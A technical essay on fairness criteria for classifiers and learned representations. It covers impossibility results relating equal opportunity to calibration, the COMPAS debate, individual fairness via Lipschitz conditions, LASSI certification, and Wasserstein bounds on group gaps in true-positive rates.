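An accepted applicant from group A has an 80% chance of repaying, while one from group B is as likely to default as to repay. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. For a group with base rate π,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

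If two groups have different base rates but the same precision, their true-positive rates and false-positive rates cannot both be equal unless the classifier makes no false positives or accepts no qualified people.

Equal opportunity doesn't constrain false-positive rates, so a classifier can satisfy it and also have equal precision in both groups. In the example, precision would be 0.8 in both groups if the false-positive rate in group B fell from 0.2 to 0.05. But the lender would then have to predict repayment much better in group B than in group A. With the ROC curves from the threshold example, equal true-positive rates of 0.8 give a precision of 0.89 in group A and 0.53 in group B.

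*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The score must be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7, for instance, are qualified. The average score of qualified people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

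*The Pokémon Theorem* contains a short proof. Let s₁ and s₀ be the average scores of qualified and unqualified people. In a calibrated score, a group's average equals its base rate, so π = πs₁ + (1 − π)s₀ in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

$$\pi_A - \pi_B = (\pi_A - \pi_B)(s_1 - s_0).$$

If the base rates differ, s₁ − s₀ must be 1, which happens only when every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. Again, the conflict arises only if the average scores of qualified people and of unqualified people must both match across groups. A calibrated score can average 0.8 for qualified people in both groups if it averages 0.2 for unqualified people in group A and 0.05 for those in group B.

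The dispute over COMPAS was largely about this conflict. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the tool's high-risk label had about the same precision for both groups. With those reoffending rates and equal precision, a tool that labelled the same share of reoffenders high-risk in each group would have a false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

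The best argument for still looking at error rates is that they describe what happens to the people being judged. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences are three years and one year, and the false-positive rates of two groups differ by 0.2, then people who would not reoffend serve on average 0.4 years longer in the group with the higher rate, even if precision is equal in both groups.

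### The spread of risk within a group

Corbett-Davies and Goel have a more basic objection, which applies even when base rates are equal. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and accepts anyone above 50%. There are two groups of 1,000 applicants. In the first, half have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. In the second, half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. Each group contains 500 people who will repay. The lender accepts 450 of them in the first group but only 300 in the second, where the chances are less spread out. The true-positive rates differ by 0.3, even though the lender's estimates were exactly right and it applied the same threshold to everyone.

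Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness depends on decisions at the margin, that is, on whether everyone faces the same threshold, but error rates also average over people far from that threshold. They recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone.

They illustrate the harm of doing otherwise with the COMPAS data, in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Here 1 means reoffending, so the equal opportunity gap is the gap in false-positive rates. They suppose that the best policy is to detain anyone with a risk above 25%. Equalising the false-positive rates with the least harm would mean detaining white defendants above 17% and Black defendants only above 31%. (One sentence in the paper reverses these thresholds, but this contradicts its account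 of who is treated too strictly.) Some low-risk white defendants would be jailed, and some high-risk Black defendants would go free and might harm people in their own communities.

A group's false-positive rate can also change without any change in how a court treats a given defendant. If a court detains 200 of the group's 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend, the rate is 0.2. If the police then arrest another 1,000 low-risk members of the group for minor drug crimes, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 0.1 and the group appears to be treated better.

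Defenders of equal opportunity can reply that the spread of risk is partly the lender's responsibility. People bunch together at 60% and 40% when the lender's information does not distinguish them well, and Hardt and colleagues want the lender to bear the cost of that. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that better information does not necessarily close the gap. In their data, risk scores separate reoffenders from others about equally well in both groups, but the false-positive rate is much higher for Black defendants. They were able to equalise the rates by blurring Black defendants' scores until the scores were barely better than chance. This lowered the false-positive rate because it moved scores towards the group's average risk of 21%, which was below the 25% threshold.

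The blurring example shows that predictions can be poor even when true-positive rates are equal. It is weaker evidence against the incentive argument, because an institution that wanted to equalise rates with little loss would adjust its thresholds and keep the information.

The strongest reply comes from another example in the same paper. A bank scores applicants only by zip code, ignoring income and credit history, and so denies loans to nearly all Black applicants, including the creditworthy ones. Its scores are calibrated, and it applies one threshold to everybody. Comparing true-positive rates would expose the problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel would also object to this bank because it ignores available information, but an outsider who sees only scores and outcomes might not know the bank had ignored anything.

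### Closing the gap by doing worse

Equal opportunity does not specify how high the shared true-positive rate should be. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that institutions can therefore satisfy equal opportunity by "levelling down", making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else.

In the main example, a tool that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital first flags more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. When further flags would reduce accuracy too much, some gap in true-positive rates remains. The hospital can close it by telling some high-risk white patients that they are low-risk. This leaves more white patients undiagnosed and helps no Black patients.

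Standard methods tend to equalize true-positive rates partly by lowering the better-off group's rate, because they search for the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Raising one group's rate a little and lowering the other's a little therefore usually loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group's rate all the way. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult data with somewhat deeper decision trees, enforcing equal true-positive rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. A report that gives only the gap would not show that the rate for men fell.

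Lowering one group's true-positive rate can sometimes help another group. A lender with a fixed amount of money, for example, may have to refuse some people in group A to lend to more people in group B. Lowering the rate has no such benefit in medical diagnosis, because diagnosing one patient doesn't prevent diagnosing another.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equal opportunity as a diagnostic but propose choosing models by requiring a minimum rate for every group. If the example lender requires a true-positive rate of at least 0.7, it leaves group A at 0.8 and raises group B from 0.6 to 0.7, so a gap of 0.1 remains. With the same ROC curves as before, the lender makes 314 mistakes, four more than with no requirement and 20 fewer than with equal rates of 0.8.

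Allowing small gaps protects groups less than the minimum-rate rule does. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes minimising a weighted count of errors while keeping the groups' false-negative rates within a small margin of each other, such as five percentage points. Suppose the lender allows a gap of 0.1 and a bad loan costs as much as two missed good ones. Among the points in the earlier table, its cheapest choice is to lower group A's true-positive rate to 0.7 and leave group B's at 0.6, which the minimum-rate rule would forbid.

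### Unqualified people and longer checklists

Because equal opportunity doesn't constrain how unqualified people are classified, the example lender can satisfy it while lending to 18% of future defaulters in group B and 10% in group A. The higher rate may not benefit group B, since borrowers who default face fees, penalties and worse access to credit. In medicine, the corresponding error is an unnecessary scan.

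Where false positives do serious harm, equalized odds addresses them by also requiring equal false-positive rates across groups, though this costs the lender more. An auditor can at least report the false-positive and false-negative rates for each group.

*The Pokémon Theorem* proves that no finite list of criteria can certify that two groups' data have the same distribution when the data can take infinitely many values. Each criterion in the theorem compares the two groups' averages of some function of people's features. For equal opportunity, the function is 1 if the classifier accepts a person and 0 otherwise, and the averages include only qualified people.

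The proof treats the difference between the two distributions as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion is satisfied when its direction is perpendicular to the difference. If the distributions differ but satisfy every criterion on the list, the direction of the difference itself gives another criterion that they fail. Unlike the conflict with precision, this holds even when base rates are equal.

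In the earlier case where every qualified person scores 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, the true-positive rates are both 1 at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 they are 1 for A and 0 for B. Checking more thresholds would reveal this difference, but by the theorem, any finite number of checks could still miss some other difference.

Hidden differences between groups pose a limited practical risk. A difference may not affect the decision, and a lender that uses a single threshold needs equal true-positive rates only at that threshold. Well-chosen criteria also leave less room for hidden differences. On COMPAS, the difference that remained after the two best criteria was too small to measure.

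The paper also extends the conflict between equalized odds and demographic parity to representations, which matters more for attempts to build fairness into the encoder. If base rates differ, a representation with the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each label, carries no information about who is qualified. An approximate version limits how nearly a decision can satisfy both criteria. The gap in acceptance rates plus the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by |TPR − FPR| in either group. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and TPR − FPR of 0.6, that sum must be at least 0.18.

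This impossibility doesn't apply to equal opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates only among qualified people. If their representations have the same distribution in both groups, any head with a single threshold will accept them at equal rates, and the representation can still separate them from unqualified people.

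## What does it mean for similar people to have similar representations?

Similar people have similar representations when the encoder gives them nearby vectors. The idea comes from individual fairness, which *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) expressed as an inequality.

### A limit on unequal treatment

The inequality needs a similarity metric d, a rule that gives every pair of people a distance for the task at hand. If M(x) is person x's chance of getting a loan, then for every pair x and y,

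$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le L\, d(x, y).$$

L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the model can stretch a distance. Dwork and colleagues leave it out because they assume d is already on the right scale. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) keeps L, but counts a model as individually fair only if L is at most 1.

Suppose two loan applicants have similar incomes and repayment histories, and a regulator sets the distance between them at 0.05. If one has a 70% chance of a loan and L is 1, the other's chance must be between 65% and 75%. If L is 4, it can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. For two applicants at a distance of 0.9, the condition allows almost any difference. It never requires a difference, so any model that gives everyone the same outcome satisfies it, including one that rejects everybody. Wu and colleagues also note this weakness. Dwork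 and colleagues therefore look for the classifier that minimizes the lender's loss among those that satisfy the condition.

The condition applies to each person's probability of getting a loan, but most lenders use a fixed threshold rather than a lottery. If the two applicants score 0.51 and 0.49 and the threshold is 0.5, one is certain to get a loan and the other is certain not to. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, prove that a classifier which makes definite decisions, and doesn't make the same one for everybody, must treat some close neighbours differently, provided that people vary continuously, without large empty spaces between them. Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem with a lottery, which would give the two applicants loans with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. With a threshold, only the scores can satisfy the condition.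 True-positive rates are calculated from decisions, so similar scores can still leave a gap between groups' rates if many qualified people are near the threshold.

In a finite dataset, some value of L always fits as long as no two people at distance zero get different scores, so calling a model Lipschitz is uninformative without giving L. The smallest L that fits depends on the pair whose scores differ most relative to their distance, so a single odd pair can determine it. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) found this maximum over all pairs too variable in experiments and switched to a more practical measure.

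### What "smooth" can refer to

A model with an encoder e and a head h has two places where distances can grow. Each has its own Lipschitz constant:

$$\|e(x)-e(y)\| \le L_e\, d(x,y), \qquad |h(z)-h(z')| \le L_h\, \|z-z'\|.$$

Together, they imply that the scores of x and y differ by at most L_h × L_e × d(x, y). If the two applicants are 0.05 apart and L_e is 2, their representations are at most 0.1 apart. With L_h = 0.5, their scores then differ by at most 0.05. With L_h = 10, they could differ by as much as 1, which is no limit because scores lie between 0 and 1. A logistic head computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Its L_h is a quarter of the length of the weight vector, so L_h values of 0.5 and 10 correspond to weight vectors of length 2 and 40.

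Closeness in representation space means little unless the head's weights are limited. If we divide every representation by 100 and multiply the head's weights by 100, every pair of representations becomes 100 times closer, but the scores and the equal opportunity gap stay the same.

Many methods measure the average difference in score, or in representation, over a list of pairs of similar people, instead of the largest difference. The average is easy to compute and to add to a training loss, but it can hide large differences. If 95 of 100 listed pairs have identical scores and the other five differ by 0.6, the average is 0.03. A small average also doesn't limit the differences within pairs that are not on the list.

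"Smooth" has another meaning in Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, where it describes the probability density of the representations. They consider an organisation that wants to share representations and guarantee that no classifier trained on them can violate demographic parity by more than a stated amount. The organisation can test this only on a finite sample, and an encoder may preserve information about group membership in details too fine for the sample to reveal. Gitiaux and Rangwala add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, which blurs such details. The expected error of the guarantee is then at most

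$$2\exp\!\left(\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right),$$

where r is the length of the longest representation before the noise and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people sampled from each group. With 10,000 people per group and noise as large as r, the error is at most 0.07. If r is three times σ, the bound is 3.6, which is useless because the violation itself can't exceed 1.

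In a test on synthetic data, a standard method trained its encoder against a network that was trained to detect group membership. The violation was only 0.05 when measured with that network, but 0.79 when measured with a new network given the same representations. With noise, the two measurements were 0.08 and 0.13, though the representations lost much of their detail.

Adding noise to the representations limits how much scores can differ between people whose representations are close. For any head, the score averaged over the noise differs between two people by at most about 0.4/σ times the distance between their representations, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. But the noise doesn't make the encoder place similar people close together. If the encoder sends two nearly identical applicants to opposite ends of the space, adding noise leaves them far apart.

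The claim about equal opportunity concerns the encoder, which should give similar people close representations. For close representations to produce close scores, the head's output must also change slowly as the representation changes. A weaker version, which is easier to train and test, requires only that the average difference between representations be small over a list of pairs. The claim does not require a smooth density.

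### Where similarity can come from

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to reflect the truth about who is similar for the task, or society's best approximation of that truth. They suggest that a regulator publicly impose the metric or a civil rights organisation publicly propose it. Fifteen years later, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, still say that individual fairness is less common in practice than group fairness because it is difficult to choose a metric.

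Suppose two applicants would both repay a loan. The one from group A has a credit score of 700, the one from group B has 640, and each has the median score for their group.

| Source of similarity | Are the two applicants similar? |
|---|---|
| Raw features | No, their credit scores are 60 points apart |
| Features with sensitive directions removed | Yes, if the removed directions account for the 60 points |
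| Human judgement | It depends on the judges |
| Rank within one's own group | Yes, both are in the middle |
| True label | Yes, both would repay |

Similarity is easiest to measure on raw features. Wu and colleagues describe a measure that compares each person's label with the average label of their nearest neighbours on non-sensitive attributes. But distance between features can be a poor measure of similarity for the task. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, whose features differ greatly but who may have a similar risk of stroke. Removing sensitive directions, as Yurochkin and colleagues do, corrects only for differences that vary with the protected attribute. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also describe a counterfactual version, which compares each person with a hypothetical copy who differs only in that attribute.

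People can judge similarity using knowledge that the features lack. Dwork and colleagues imagine a panel of experts who state the distance between two people on request. They expect machine learning to supply many of the distances within a group, but say that comparing people from different groups may need human insight. Comparisons between groups matter most for equal opportunity. Experts are expensive, so *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses their judgements on only a small sample of pairs. No method based on a sample can guarantee the condition for every pair. Other researchers record similarity as a graph, with a link between each pair of similar people.

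The idea of judging similarity by rank within a group comes from a remark by Dwork and colleagues about affirmative action. If unequal access to resources has kept people from developing their potential, they write, it may be more appropriate to treat one of the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to one of the strongest members of the other group, regardless of the measured distance between them. Some college admissions offices do something like this when they add points to disadvantaged students' SAT scores.

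The true label is the source closest to equal opportunity. If all qualified people were at distance zero from each other, the inequality would force the model to give them all the same score, so the true-positive rates would be equal. But a lender doesn't know the label when it decides, so it can use the label only to choose training pairs.

Wherever the distance comes from, someone must also choose a tolerance, the largest distance at which two people still count as similar. Two applicants 0.05 apart are similar if the tolerance is 0.1 but not if it is 0.01. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) objects that most research refines the distance but leaves the tolerance vague or dependent on the method, which makes evaluations inconsistent.

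### Trusting the data or assuming equal groups

The choice between raw scores and ranks depends on what one believes about the data. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the construct space, the qualities a decision-maker cares about, from the observed space, the measurements available. For example, an employer cares about knowledge of the job but sees years of experience. Nobody can directly observe the qualities in the construct space, so any claim about who is truly similar rests on an assumption.

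One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that distances between people's measurements are nearly the same as distances between their true qualities. If so, the applicants with credit scores of 700 and 640 really differ in creditworthiness, and an encoder may give them different representations.

The alternative assumption is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities. The 60-point gap between the groups' midpoints then comes from how the score measures people. If the score also ranks people correctly within each group, the two applicants are equally creditworthy and the encoder should give them similar representations. As a real example of doubtful measurement, Friedler and colleagues cite research that verbal SAT questions work differently for African-American students.

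The two assumptions can also disagree about people with identical scores. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, and an applicant from each group scores 670. The two applicants are the same if what you see is what you get, but far apart if the groups are equal underneath, because the applicant from group A outscores 27% of that group and the applicant from group B outscores 73% of theirs.

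Friedler and colleagues prove that if the measurements are trustworthy, a method that treats people with similar measurements alike also treats truly similar people alike, because the errors only add up. Without that assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. Equalising outcomes between groups likewise depends on an assumption, that the groups are equal in underlying ability. If they are, it prevents discrimination, but if they are not, members of the stronger group get worse decisions than less able members of the other.

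*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the same two assumptions to labels. "What you see is what you get" means that the recorded label is the true one, and "we're all equal" means that the true label is independent of group. The second assumption creates a problem for anyone who pairs people by rank and then measures the equal opportunity gap. The example lender's records show base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. If equal shares of each group would truly repay, at least one of those rates is wrong, and any true-positive rate calculated from the same records may be wrong too. Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to mean that the groups do differ, but through circumstances that shouldn't count against anyone, such as the quality of a neighbourhood school, and in that case the records can be accurate.

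### Generating similar faces

Choosing a metric is especially hard for photographs, because comparing faces pixel by pixel reveals little about whether two people are similar. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, avoid this problem by generating photographs of similar people. Their method, LASSI, uses Glow, a neural network that can convert a photograph into a vector and the vector back into the same photograph.

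To find a direction for pale skin, they average the vectors of faces with that attribute and subtract the average for faces without it. Moving a face's vector along this direction and converting it back gives a similar face with paler or darker skin. If v is the original vector and a is the direction, the people who count as similar are

$$\{\, v + t\,a \;:\; |t| \le \varepsilon \,\},$$

a line segment that contains infinitely many faces.

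A second network maps Glow's vector to a representation of 512 numbers, and a linear head uses that representation to predict, for example, whether the person is smiling. During training, LASSI samples ten faces from the segment and penalises the distance between the original face's representation and the farthest of the ten faces' representations.

That penalty guarantees nothing about faces that weren't sampled, so LASSI then tries to certify each photograph. It first uses random changes along the segment to compute a smoothed representation and a radius within which the smoothed representations of all the similar faces must lie. It then applies randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the representation many times and takes the head's most common decision. If at least a share p of the noisy copies get that decision, it can't change within a distance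 of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations. With σ = 2.5 and p = 0.99, that distance is 5.8. If the distance exceeds the radius around the similar faces, they all get the same decision, and LASSI certifies the photograph. Each certificate holds with a probability of at least 98.9%.

Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on 312 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. For predicting smiles, they report these averages over five runs:

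| Attribute varied | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, LASSI | Certified, ordinary model | Certified, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 86.3% | 85.9% | 0.6% | 98.0% |
| Young | 86.3% | 86.3% | 38.2% | 98.8% |
| Blond hair | 86.3% | 86.4% | 3.4% | 94.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 86.3% | 85.6% | 0.4% | 91.3% |
| Pale skin, young and blond hair | 86.2% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 86.5% |

The certified rates exaggerate the change in behaviour, because a model can treat similar faces alike without being certified to do so. Peychev and colleagues compared the decision on each photograph with the decisions at the two ends of its pale-skin segment. The ordinary model was consistent for 78.4% of photographs and LASSI for 99.6%, a much smaller improvement than the rise in the certified rate from 0.6% to 98.0%.

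The results also depend heavily on the definition of similarity. The ordinary model's certified rate was 0.6% when the pale-skin direction was a difference of averages, but 89.0% when the estimate allowed for correlations between skin tone and smiling. The difference of averages probably changes other traits that go with pale skin in the photographs, though the new direction may also just alter the faces less.

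Because CelebA has no photographs of one person with different skin tones, Peychev and colleagues checked the certificates on computer-generated images of simple objects seen from 15 angles. The models classified each object's colour after training on data in which colour and angle were correlated. The ordinary model gave different answers for the same object from different angles in 69.3% of cases and LASSI in 0.3%, and LASSI had certified none of the inconsistent cases.

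Peychev and colleagues state that LASSI does not guarantee group fairness. Each certificate compares a real face with altered versions of itself. It can't show whether the model recognises smiles equally often among the pale-skinned and dark-skinned people in the data, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect the prediction.

More recent work has tried to reduce the computation needed for certification. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts with a network that is provably fair to individuals, then randomises the sensitive features during training in a way that the paper proves cannot introduce bias. The trained network therefore doesn't need a computationally intensive check afterwards. Fairness tests on six benchmark tasks agreed with the proof.

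## Why would smoothness narrow the gap between groups?

Suppose a model gives similar people similar scores, and each qualified person in one group has a similar qualified counterpart in the other. The qualified members of the two groups must then have similar average scores. But equal opportunity compares their acceptance rates, which can differ greatly even when their average scores are similar.

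### Matching qualified people in pairs

For example, three qualified people in group A might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and three in group B might score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the averages are 0.7 and 0.6. If we match them in order, the scores in every pair differ by 0.1, which is also the difference between the averages. A worse matching pairs 0.9 with 0.4, 0.7 with 0.6, and 0.5 with 0.8, giving differences of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. These still average 0.1, but their absolute values average 0.3. The average absolute difference under any matching is therefore an upper limit on the gap in average scores, and the best matching gives the lowest limit.

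The groups can be different sizes. The example lender has 500 qualified applicants in group A and 200 in group B, so each person in B gets two and a half partners from A, and some people in A are split between two partners.

The argument uses the average difference over the matched pairs, not the largest. A method that trains a model on a list of similar pairs can therefore limit the gap without limiting the Lipschitz constant, provided that the pairs match the groups' qualified members with each other and leave nobody out. If the list omits 10% of each group's qualified members, the omitted people's scores could differ by as much as 1. An average difference of 0.03 among the rest then allows a gap of 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1, or about 0.13. Pairs within one group, or between a qualified and an unqualified person, don't count towards this limit.

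### The bound on average scores

Let μ_a and μ_b be the distributions of representations among the qualified members of groups a and b, and let s(z) be the score that the head gives to representation z. A matching is a way of drawing pairs (Z, Z′) so that Z follows μ_a and Z′ follows μ_b. If the head has Lipschitz constant L, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[s \mid Y=1, A=a] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid Y=1, A=b]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}[s(Z)-s(Z')]\big| \le \mathbb{E}\,|s(Z)-s(Z')| \le L\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Z-Z'\|.$$

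The equality holds because each half of the pair has the right distribution. The first inequality replaces signed differences with absolute ones, and the second applies the Lipschitz condition to each pair. Since the result holds for every matching, it holds for the one with the smallest average distance, which is how the Wasserstein distance W₁ is defined:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[s \mid Y=1, A=a] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid Y=1, A=b]\big| \le L \cdot W_1(\mu_a, \mu_b).$$

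This argument adapts a theorem that Dwork and colleagues used to connect individual fairness with demographic parity. The theorem holds for any two distributions of people, so we can apply it to the groups' qualified members instead of the whole groups. If each person is accepted with probability equal to their score, as in Dwork and colleagues' lottery, the average score of a group's qualified members is its true-positive rate, so the bound directly limits the equal opportunity gap.

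Dwork and colleagues also prove a converse. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some classifier that satisfies the individual fairness condition has a gap as large as W₁. So individual fairness can allow a large gap when the groups are far apart, and nobody can tighten the bound without knowing more about the head.

For a particular head, however, the bound can be far larger than the actual difference in outputs, because distance between groups matters only along directions that the head uses. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with two features, only one of which differs between the groups, and the model gives that feature a tiny weight. If the groups are 10 apart on that feature and the weight is 0.001, the model's outputs differ by only 0.01 on average, while the bound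 is about 10.

### Why the bound needs the true label

Most published versions of the bound compare whole groups. In *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) state that the average scores of two groups differ by at most the head's Lipschitz constant times the W₁ distance between the groups' representations. They train an encoder to reduce that distance while keeping enough information to reconstruct each person's data. On the Adult data, the average scores of five racial groups ranged from 0.153 to 0.261 with the original features and from 0.237 to 0.240 with the learned representation. The F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, fell from 0.64 to 0.42.

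Making two groups' representations closer overall doesn't always make those of their qualified members closer. Suppose an encoder represents each person by their rank within their own group, from 0 to 1, and qualified people rank above unqualified people in each group. The two groups then have the same distribution, so W₁ between them is zero. But if the base rates are 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, the qualified people are the top half of A and the top fifth of B, and W₁ between them is 0.15. A lender that accepts everyone ranked above 0.8 accepts 20% of each group, including all the qualified people in group B but only 40% of those in group A, an equal opportunity gap of 0.6. This may help explain why a method that pulled whole groups' hidden vectors together roughly doubled the gap for gender in Liu and colleagues' tests on Adult.

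Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves a related bound that does use the label. If a model's predictions have Lipschitz constant L, the average size of its errors differs between groups by at most

$$\sqrt{L^2+1}\;\cdot\;W_1,$$

where W₁ now compares people's features and labels together. Groups with different base rates are always some distance apart on this measure. For the example lender, any matching must pair at least 30% of people with someone who has a different label, so W₁ is at least 0.3, and with L = 1 the bound is at least 0.42.

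Restricting Zhao's argument to qualified people removes this problem. A qualified person's error is one minus their score, so the gap in average error equals the gap in average score. Qualified people all have the same label, so the label adds nothing to the distances, and the factor shrinks from √(L² + 1) to L. This gives the bound derived above, which can be zero even when base rates differ.

### From the similarity metric to the representation

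So far, the distance has been measured between representations. The claim, however, starts with people who are similar under some metric d, and relies on the encoder to give them similar representations. Take the best matching of the two groups' qualified members under d. An encoder with Lipschitz constant L_e stretches the distance within each pair by at most L_e. Another matching may be better once everyone is encoded, but that can only lower the average. Hence

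$$W_1(\text{representations}) \le L_e \cdot W_1(\text{people, under } d),$$

and the gap in average scores is at most L_h × L_e × W₁(people, under d), where L_h is the head's constant.

Smoothness controls the first two factors, but the third depends on who counts as similar. If d is the difference in credit score divided by 100, and qualified members of group B score 60 points lower throughout, the third factor is 0.6. A smooth encoder with L_e = 1 can then still keep the groups 0.6 apart. A metric based on the true label makes the third factor zero, because it puts all qualified people at distance zero from each other.

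### Halving the score gap without changing a decision

Suppose the representation is a single number z. Qualified people are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.0 in group A and from 0.2 to 0.8 in group B, and unqualified people are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 in both. The best matching between the two groups of qualified people pairs each person in A with the person in B whose z is 0.2 lower, so W₁ = 0.2. The lender accepts anyone who scores above 0.5.

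| | Score = z | Score = 0.25 + 0.5z |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the head | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average score, qualified, A | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average score, qualified, B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap in average score | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| True-positive rate, A | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| True-positive rate, B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The second head is twice as smooth and halves the gap in average scores, as the bound predicts. But it also moves every applicant's score closer to the threshold. Since 0.25 + 0.5z is above 0.5 exactly when z is above 0.5, every applicant gets the same decision as before.

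Miroshnikov and colleagues prove an identity that explains the difference. For qualified people, it states that the W₁ between two groups' scores equals the equal opportunity gap added up over all possible thresholds:

$$W_1(\text{scores}) = \int \big|\text{TPR}_a(t) - \text{TPR}_b(t)\big|\,dt.$$

With score = z, the gap is 0.33 at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 and falls gradually to zero at 0.2 and 1.0. With the flatter score, the gap is still 0.33, but only at thresholds from 0.45 to 0.65, which is half the range. The lender's threshold of 0.5 is in both ranges, so the lender's gap is 0.33 with either score.

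Miroshnikov and colleagues consider it an advantage that W₁ changes when scores are rescaled. They write about financial firms, which often check a model for bias before the threshold is known and may base decisions on the score itself. If a bank sets interest rates in proportion to the score, halving the score gap halves the difference in rates. But the same property makes W₁ misleading for accept-or-reject decisions.

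Under the lottery in Dwork and colleagues' framework, flattening would reduce the equal opportunity gap from 0.2 to 0.1, because the acceptance rate for qualified people in group A would fall from 0.7 to 0.6 while the rate for qualified people in group B stayed at 0.5. The rate for unqualified people would rise from 0.4 to 0.45. Qualified people in group B would be no better off on average, because those with scores below 0.5 would gain only as much as those with scores above 0.5 would lose.

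Flattening can also happen during training. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes a common shortcut of computing a fairness penalty from the raw score instead of the yes-or-no decision, and adds that it can be applied to equal opportunity by counting only people with the positive label. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) examines similar substitutes for demographic parity and shows a case where the best model under them is close to one with all its weights at zero. Such a model is fair because it gives everyone the same score, but it is useless for prediction.

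The same explanation may apply to a result from Feng and colleagues, who found that scores became more equal across groups when they trained the head with stronger regularisation. Stronger regularisation pushes the head's weights towards zero, which flattens the scores. Feng and colleagues measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' average scores, which moves towards 1 as scores flatten, so their result doesn't show that any decisions became more equal.

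The distance gives the equal opportunity gap exactly if we compute it on the decisions themselves. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) proves this for a related quantity, the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is zero when two variables are independent. Among people with the same true label, the measured dependence between group and correct classification equals a constant times a weighted sum of the groups' equal opportunity gaps, where each gap compares a group with the average for everyone with that label. But decisions jump from no to yes at the threshold, so a small distance between representations doesn't ensure a small one between decisions.

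### A bound for decisions

The pairing argument can still limit the gap in decisions if few people are close to the threshold. If we match the qualified members of groups a and b as before, group a's true-positive rate can exceed group b's by at most the share of pairs in which the lender accepts the member of a and rejects the member of b.

Choose any margin m above zero, and let t be the threshold. In each of these pairs, either the person from b scores within m below t, or the two scores differ by more than m. The average difference is at most L × W₁, so the share of pairs that differ by more than m is at most L × W₁ / m, since otherwise the average would be higher. Therefore

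$$\text{TPR}_a \le \text{TPR}_b + \Pr\nolimits_b(t-m < s \le t) + \frac{L}{m}\,W_1,$$

where the middle term is the share of group b's qualified members who score within m below the threshold. Swapping the groups gives the limit in the other direction.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, m is 0.25 and L × W₁ is 0.02. If 2% of group b's qualified members score between 0.25 and 0.5, group a's true-positive rate can exceed group b's by at most 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. If 30% of them score in that range, the limit is 0.38, even though the model is just as smooth and the groups are just as close.

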